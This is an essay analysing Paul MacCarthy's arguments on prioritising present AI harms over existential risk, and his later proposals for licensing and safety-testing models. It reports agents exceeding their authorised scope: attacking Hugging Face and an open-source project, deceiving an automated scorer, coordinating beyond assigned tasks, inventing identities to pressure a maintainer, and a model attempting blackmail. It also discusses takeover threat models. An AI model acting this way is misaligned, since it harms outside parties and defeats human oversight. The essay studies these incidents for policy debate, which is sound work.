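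The agents also took instructions from each other. One assigned work to hundreds of others, and a quarter of the 100 agents in the sample were acting at least partly on an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. Some ended their own runs to gather information for the rest. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain this. But it had not asked these agents to help one another, and helping often didn't benefit the helper's own task. MacCarthy's claim that models will do what "developers and deployers tell them to do" doesn't describe this behaviour very well.

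The sacrifices are evidence against any general drive to survive. One agent with plenty of budget left reasoned that its own chances might already be close to zero, so sacrificing itself was rational. Under the paper-clip argument, a system should treat its survival the same way, giving it up when that serves the goal.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that training could not have reinforced the whole plan directly, because the agents had never attacked Hugging Face in training. Cotra thinks training produced both particular habits, such as looking for places to leave messages, and a general ability to plan. For example, the agents worked hard to get better internet access because it might be useful to the group, often without a specific idea of how it would help them cheat. That is close to Bengio's subgoal of controlling the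 environment.

### The AISI incident

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of AI agents' hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the agents, which ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and had created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. AISI had deliberately given them access to the open internet and turned off some of the safety filters.

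In August AISI said the case pointed to "a shift in the risk landscape", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). Harm can come from people who deliberately misuse models, but also from agents that "take unintended action beyond their authorized scope". In an October follow-up on why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked the project, AISI called the behaviour an alignment failure. MacCarthy's account allows for such a failure, because a misspecified task can cause harm that nobody intended.

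A superintelligent system would no doubt know that nobody wants a world full of paper clips, as people often point out when they object to the paper-clip argument, but knowing what people want is not enough to make a system act on it. Many of the agents at OpenAI recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was out of scope and joined it anyway.

The incidents also weaken the claim that harm stays within one domain. Both began as tests and ended with actions against people or organisations outside the tests. Both stayed within computer security, as MacCarthy could point out, but hospitals, banks and power companies depend on it.

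### The sceptics' case

Other writers think talk of rogue AI overestimates machines. The internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller finds the evidence for machine autonomy weak in his 2025 *Journal of Cyber Policy* paper, *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a future in which people and organisations keep most of the control, and dismisses the usual conception of superintelligence as incoherent. Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* says the researchers behind this view doubt that future AI could seize power in the physical world or would be motivated to try.

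The National Interest (2026) applies a similar argument to the Hugging Face break-in. People turned down the safety limits at OpenAI, designed the sealed test environment, and gave the agents a tool that could reach the internet. People could also have reviewed and changed each of these decisions. This version of the tool view seems right about responsibility, but it is less convincing as reassurance, because those decisions allowed an attack on Hugging Face that nobody had decided to make.

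If autonomy means choosing one's own ultimate purposes, the incidents of 2026 are weak evidence for it, because the agents were still trying to pass a test that people had set them. A reader who commented on Cotra's essay about the break-in suggested that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator had become useful ways to do so. The paper-clip argument relies on the same kind of behavior. Doubts about machine autonomy do not refute it, because it does not require machines to choose their own purposes.

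The agents' limited abilities are a better reason to doubt the danger. They never found a general way to fool the scorer. Most of them stopped running on July 12, probably because something outside the group ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest a day later. Cotra still writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating of six months earlier. Cotra expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and thinks this could grow until the agents controlled the company's later models.

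That figure is a personal impression, and many uncertain steps separate a hidden operation from control of a company. The agents in July mostly tried to deceive an automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak attempts to hide from people. But the agents hardly needed to hide. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, a team at OpenAI saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation.

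## Should present harms come first?

MacCarthy concludes in his 2025 Brookings essay that urgent harms should get most of the effort because the existential danger is remote and resources are scarce, but that research on misalignment in today's models should continue.

Only the Brookings essay on moral status lists those harms in full: bias, national security, copyright, the development of chemical or biological weapons, disinformation, and offensive cybersecurity.

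It is an odd list to set against existential risk, because a court can compensate someone rejected by a biased hiring program, but nobody can undo a pandemic. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two main routes by which AI might cause human extinction. One is accident or misuse, where the chief worry is biological and chemical weapons. One AI system built to design medicines turned out to be just as good at generating thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. By July 2026 MacCarthy was using similar language. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) refers to "existential risks from biological weapons and cybersecurity", both of which were on the 2025 list of present harms.

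MacCarthy therefore needs to distinguish harm that people do with AI from harm that follows when people lose control of it. This distinction is easier to defend, because a terrorist needs only a capable model, not a superintelligent one. But it means MacCarthy can't use the simplest reason for the ordering, that present harms are real and existential ones are speculative, because nobody has yet caused a pandemic with AI either.

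Some work on present harms may indirectly reduce existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, a 2022 paper, argues that today's AI can make other existential risks worse through its effects on politics and society. For instance, disinformation might make it harder for governments to cooperate in a pandemic. The paper doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, but if it is right, MacCarthy's priorities do more for long-term safety than they seem to.

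### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng did make the remark about Mars that MacCarthy repeats, and he gave his reasons in the 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said that AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, but that this was so far away "that I don't know how to productively work on that". He was more worried about jobs, and *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he said much the same at a conference in 2016.

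MacCarthy can't use either of Ng's reasons, and without them the Mars comparison is only a vivid way of saying "not yet". He follows LeCun in thinking in years or decades, not in centuries as Ng did, and he sees useful work to do where Ng saw none.

Stuart Russell, one of the scientists behind the 2014 warning, answered Ng in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. To show why work on the problem should start early, he says that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a solution. Russell also thinks Ng's Mars comparison is false, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies are putting enormous resources into more capable AI. A closer match, he says, would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe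 when they got there.

This reply doesn't depend on superintelligence being close. In Scientific American, Russell wrote that there were "probably decades" to plan for it, and still objected to researchers who dismissed the problem. Someone could therefore accept everything MacCarthy says about timing and still reject his advice.

There is still a case for waiting. Engineers can study an asteroid's size and orbit decades ahead, but AI researchers in 2015 didn't know what kind of system they would have to control, and could easily have spent years studying machines that nobody went on to build. Safety research probably becomes more productive as the systems available to study become more like the dangerous ones. This argument for delay was stronger in 2015 than in 2025, when MacCarthy could already cite a model that had attempted blackmail.

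### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose solving the alignment problem takes 10 years of full effort. We could wait 5 years to start if superintelligence is 15 years away, but we needed to start 5 years ago if it is only 5 years away.

MacCarthy wants less of this work rather than none, so suppose also that half the effort produces half the progress. In the 15-year case, researchers could work at half effort for the first 5 years and get 2.5 years' worth done. They could then do the remaining 7.5 years' worth at full effort and finish in year 12.5. MacCarthy's advice is good in this case, and society gets 5 years of extra work on bias or cyberattacks. In the 5-year case, half effort would finish a quarter of the job and full effort would finish half, so changing the priorities would help but wouldn't be enough. Researchers would have to work much faster, or developers would have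 to slow down.

Now suppose that the two cases are equally likely. The average wait is then 10 years, exactly as long as alignment takes. A planner who relied on that average would start at once and expect to finish just in time, but would have a 50% chance of finishing 5 years late.

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk for a technology that threatens the species. By comparison, NASA's managers were aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 when the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, and its engineers thought the real figure was about one in 100.

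Price was criticising an editorial in *Nature* that called for people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. MacCarthy doesn't go nearly that far, and a danger can be much too serious to ignore and still deserve less than half the budget. Still, the principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to set the danger aside, and calling it "remote" is a weak answer without some estimate of how remote. The principle also applies to biological weapons, which are on MacCarthy's own list. Price would rather have the same community work on near and distant risks together, partly because decisions made now can limit the choices available later.

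### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Emily Bender's complaint that the warnings of 2023 were a distraction was common. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, a 2023 essay that tries to reconcile the two camps, reports that people who study discrimination and inequality felt that work on existential risk was drawing funding, students and government support away from their own work. Some people in the existential risk camp dispute that this imbalance exists.

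Swoboda and colleagues break the complaint down into claims they can check. The claims are that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. For each claim, they ask whether the effect is real, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

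Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives have long had a large influence on the regulation of their industries, and tobacco and energy companies gained that influence while playing down risks. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent a loss of control, so a regulator may have to choose between the two goals.

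One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The bigger weakness is that the evidence is mostly examples. Newsom's bills show that politicians hadn't forgotten about present harms, but we can't tell from them what politicians would have done if nobody had warned of extinction.

Researchers can make that comparison experimentally, at least for public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about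 immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how much those outcomes would matter. Participants in the third experiment rated all three.

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm, though this effect faded in the third. The only sign of distraction was in the second experiment, where the headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result just missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the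 number of tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. People in every group of the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the idea that frightening people about extinction makes them care less about bias or lost jobs. It is much weaker evidence about governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey of research, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Those are MacCarthy's concern. Voters can worry about both extinction and present harms, but safety researchers have to divide their time between them unless one project serves both purposes.

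### From rules for lenders to tests for models

In 2020 MacCarthy thought it was a mistake to regulate AI as if it were one thing. In his Brookings report that year, *AI needs more regulation, not less*, he called AI "just a collection of statistical techniques" and said a federal AI commission with uniform rules would make no sense. He argued that the regulator for each field should write the rules for uses of AI in that field, an approach known as *sectoral regulation*.

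MacCarthy wanted those rules early, before companies had done much damage. The report's precedent is the credit card industry, which made customers pay for fraudulent purchases on stolen cards until Congress limited their liability in 1974. Because the payment networks could no longer pass on all their losses, they developed one of the first commercial uses of neural networks, to spot unusual spending. MacCarthy hoped that a law on software that scores videos of job applicants might do similar good.

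The warnings of 2023 did not change this position. In *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, published that October, MacCarthy (2023) wanted the consumer finance agency to police AI in lending and the equal employment agency to police it in hiring, with new powers that might include access to training data and models. MacCarthy wanted Congress to pass specific laws for harms that no law covered, such as some invasions of privacy, but wrote that the answer "is not to regulate the AI models". The one new regulator MacCarthy wanted was for digital platforms such as search engines and social media. MacCarthy replied to those who thought AI should take precedence that "Congress can do more than one thing at a time", which also applied in 2025.

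The 2025 essay proposes no regulation of models either, and leaves protective measures for later.

In the summer of 2026, MacCarthy called for such measures in two articles published within days of each other. On July 29, Beier and MacCarthy proposed requiring a government licence for every frontier model, the most capable type of AI model. Approved independent auditors would examine each model against standards from a neutral technical agency, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). At least at first, the standards would cover only cybersecurity, biological risks and loss of control, which Beier and MacCarthy define as harmful autonomous action without meaningful human oversight or the ability to intervene.

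MacCarthy's own article, *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (Just Security, 2026), followed around the start of August. He calls for testing all AI models for the same three risks, before and after release. A model could enter the American market only if it passed, and regulators could withdraw it if later tests revealed a flaw.

MacCarthy leaves open who should do the testing. One candidate is an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a US-led body of this kind on July 14, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026). Another candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that already evaluates models. Under the draft Great American AI Act, CAISI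 would oversee a network of vetted auditors. MacCarthy thinks a neutral international agency might ultimately be best, and that China could help build it.

All of this goes well beyond federal policy at the time. According to the Hoover Institution (2026), an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with government evaluators and specified that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls it too small for reliable testing, which is more specific than MacCarthy was about the shortage of resources in 2025. But a larger budget would pay for tests of biological and cyber risks as well as loss of control, so present and existential dangers hardly compete for funding at CAISI.

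MacCarthy's article was prompted by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than its American rivals. On July 27 Moonshot released the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone could download, modify and run it. American officials accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable 5, a practice called distillation, and discussed restrictions on Chinese models. MacCarthy finds the accusation technically weak and thinks a company with such a complaint should take it to the US International Trade Commission. He also thinks Chinese models should face the same safety tests as American ones. China already screens models before release, including American ones, but it screens them for political content.

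MacCarthy calls Anthropic's proposal to safety-test all sufficiently capable models, whether or not their weights are public, the right solution. But Anthropic also wanted policies to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, which he sees as an indirect way of getting rid of its main open-source competitors. As evidence that Chinese models can be useful for safety, he points out that Hugging Face used one to help analyse the July break-in after an American model refused because the request looked like hacking.

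The proposal is weakest for models like Kimi K3, whose weights people can download. Regulators can order companies to stop selling a model, but they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and users may modify a model after it has passed its tests. MacCarthy admits that passing the tests would not guarantee safety. He claims that it would reduce the risk "to a manageable level" but gives no evidence.

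Between 2023 and 2026, MacCarthy went from opposing the regulation of models to proposing it, and from treating loss of control as a problem for later to wanting tests for it now. His preference for early rules over bans or later repairs dates from 2020. Neither of the 2026 articles withdraws his claim that general intelligence is remote or his advice to put present harms first. The *Just Security* article gives the Hugging Face break-in as the reason testing has become urgent, and a break-in by existing agents is a present harm. MacCarthy could say that his priorities are the same and that the list of present harms now includes one more danger.

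### Does "extremely risky" imply a pause?

MacCarthy warns about building general intelligence before there is some progress on alignment. This becomes a case for stopping until that progress has come if we add only the premise that companies shouldn't take an extreme risk with everybody's lives. MacCarthy never states that premise or draws the conclusion. One could resist the conclusion by pointing to the prisoner's dilemma between companies, but the essay doesn't do this.

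MacCarthy has accepted a similar conclusion about facial recognition, a much smaller danger. In the 2020 report, MacCarthy prefers regulation to a ban, but grants that "a ban or moratorium might make sense" if the only alternative is to correct mistakes after the fact. With a superintelligent system, people might not get the chance to correct mistakes, so MacCarthy's views seem to imply something like a conditional pause.

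Such a pause would differ from the six-month one that the pause letter asked for. It might never begin, if alignment research went well, or it might last for decades. Somebody would also have to decide when general intelligence was close and how much progress was enough, and "some progress" is a very low bar. They would have to decide before superintelligence exists. Swoboda and colleagues see the pause letter as one attempt to use such a checkpoint. They doubt that people could rely on checkpoints after that point, because a superintelligent system could probably manipulate its way past them.

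The tests that MacCarthy proposed in 2026 supply part of what is missing, since a model that failed the loss-of-control test could not go on sale. But the 2025 warning was about *developing* dangerous systems, and a company could keep a failed model and use it to build the next one. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model. Anthropic later reported that its own models had got onto the open internet and attacked three organisations. Neither company noticed the attacks while they were happening. Beier and MacCarthy would also treat audits as approved if the government took too long to respond, as happens with company mergers. A conditional pause would instead have to make developers wait for approval, and it would have to cover development inside the laboratory.
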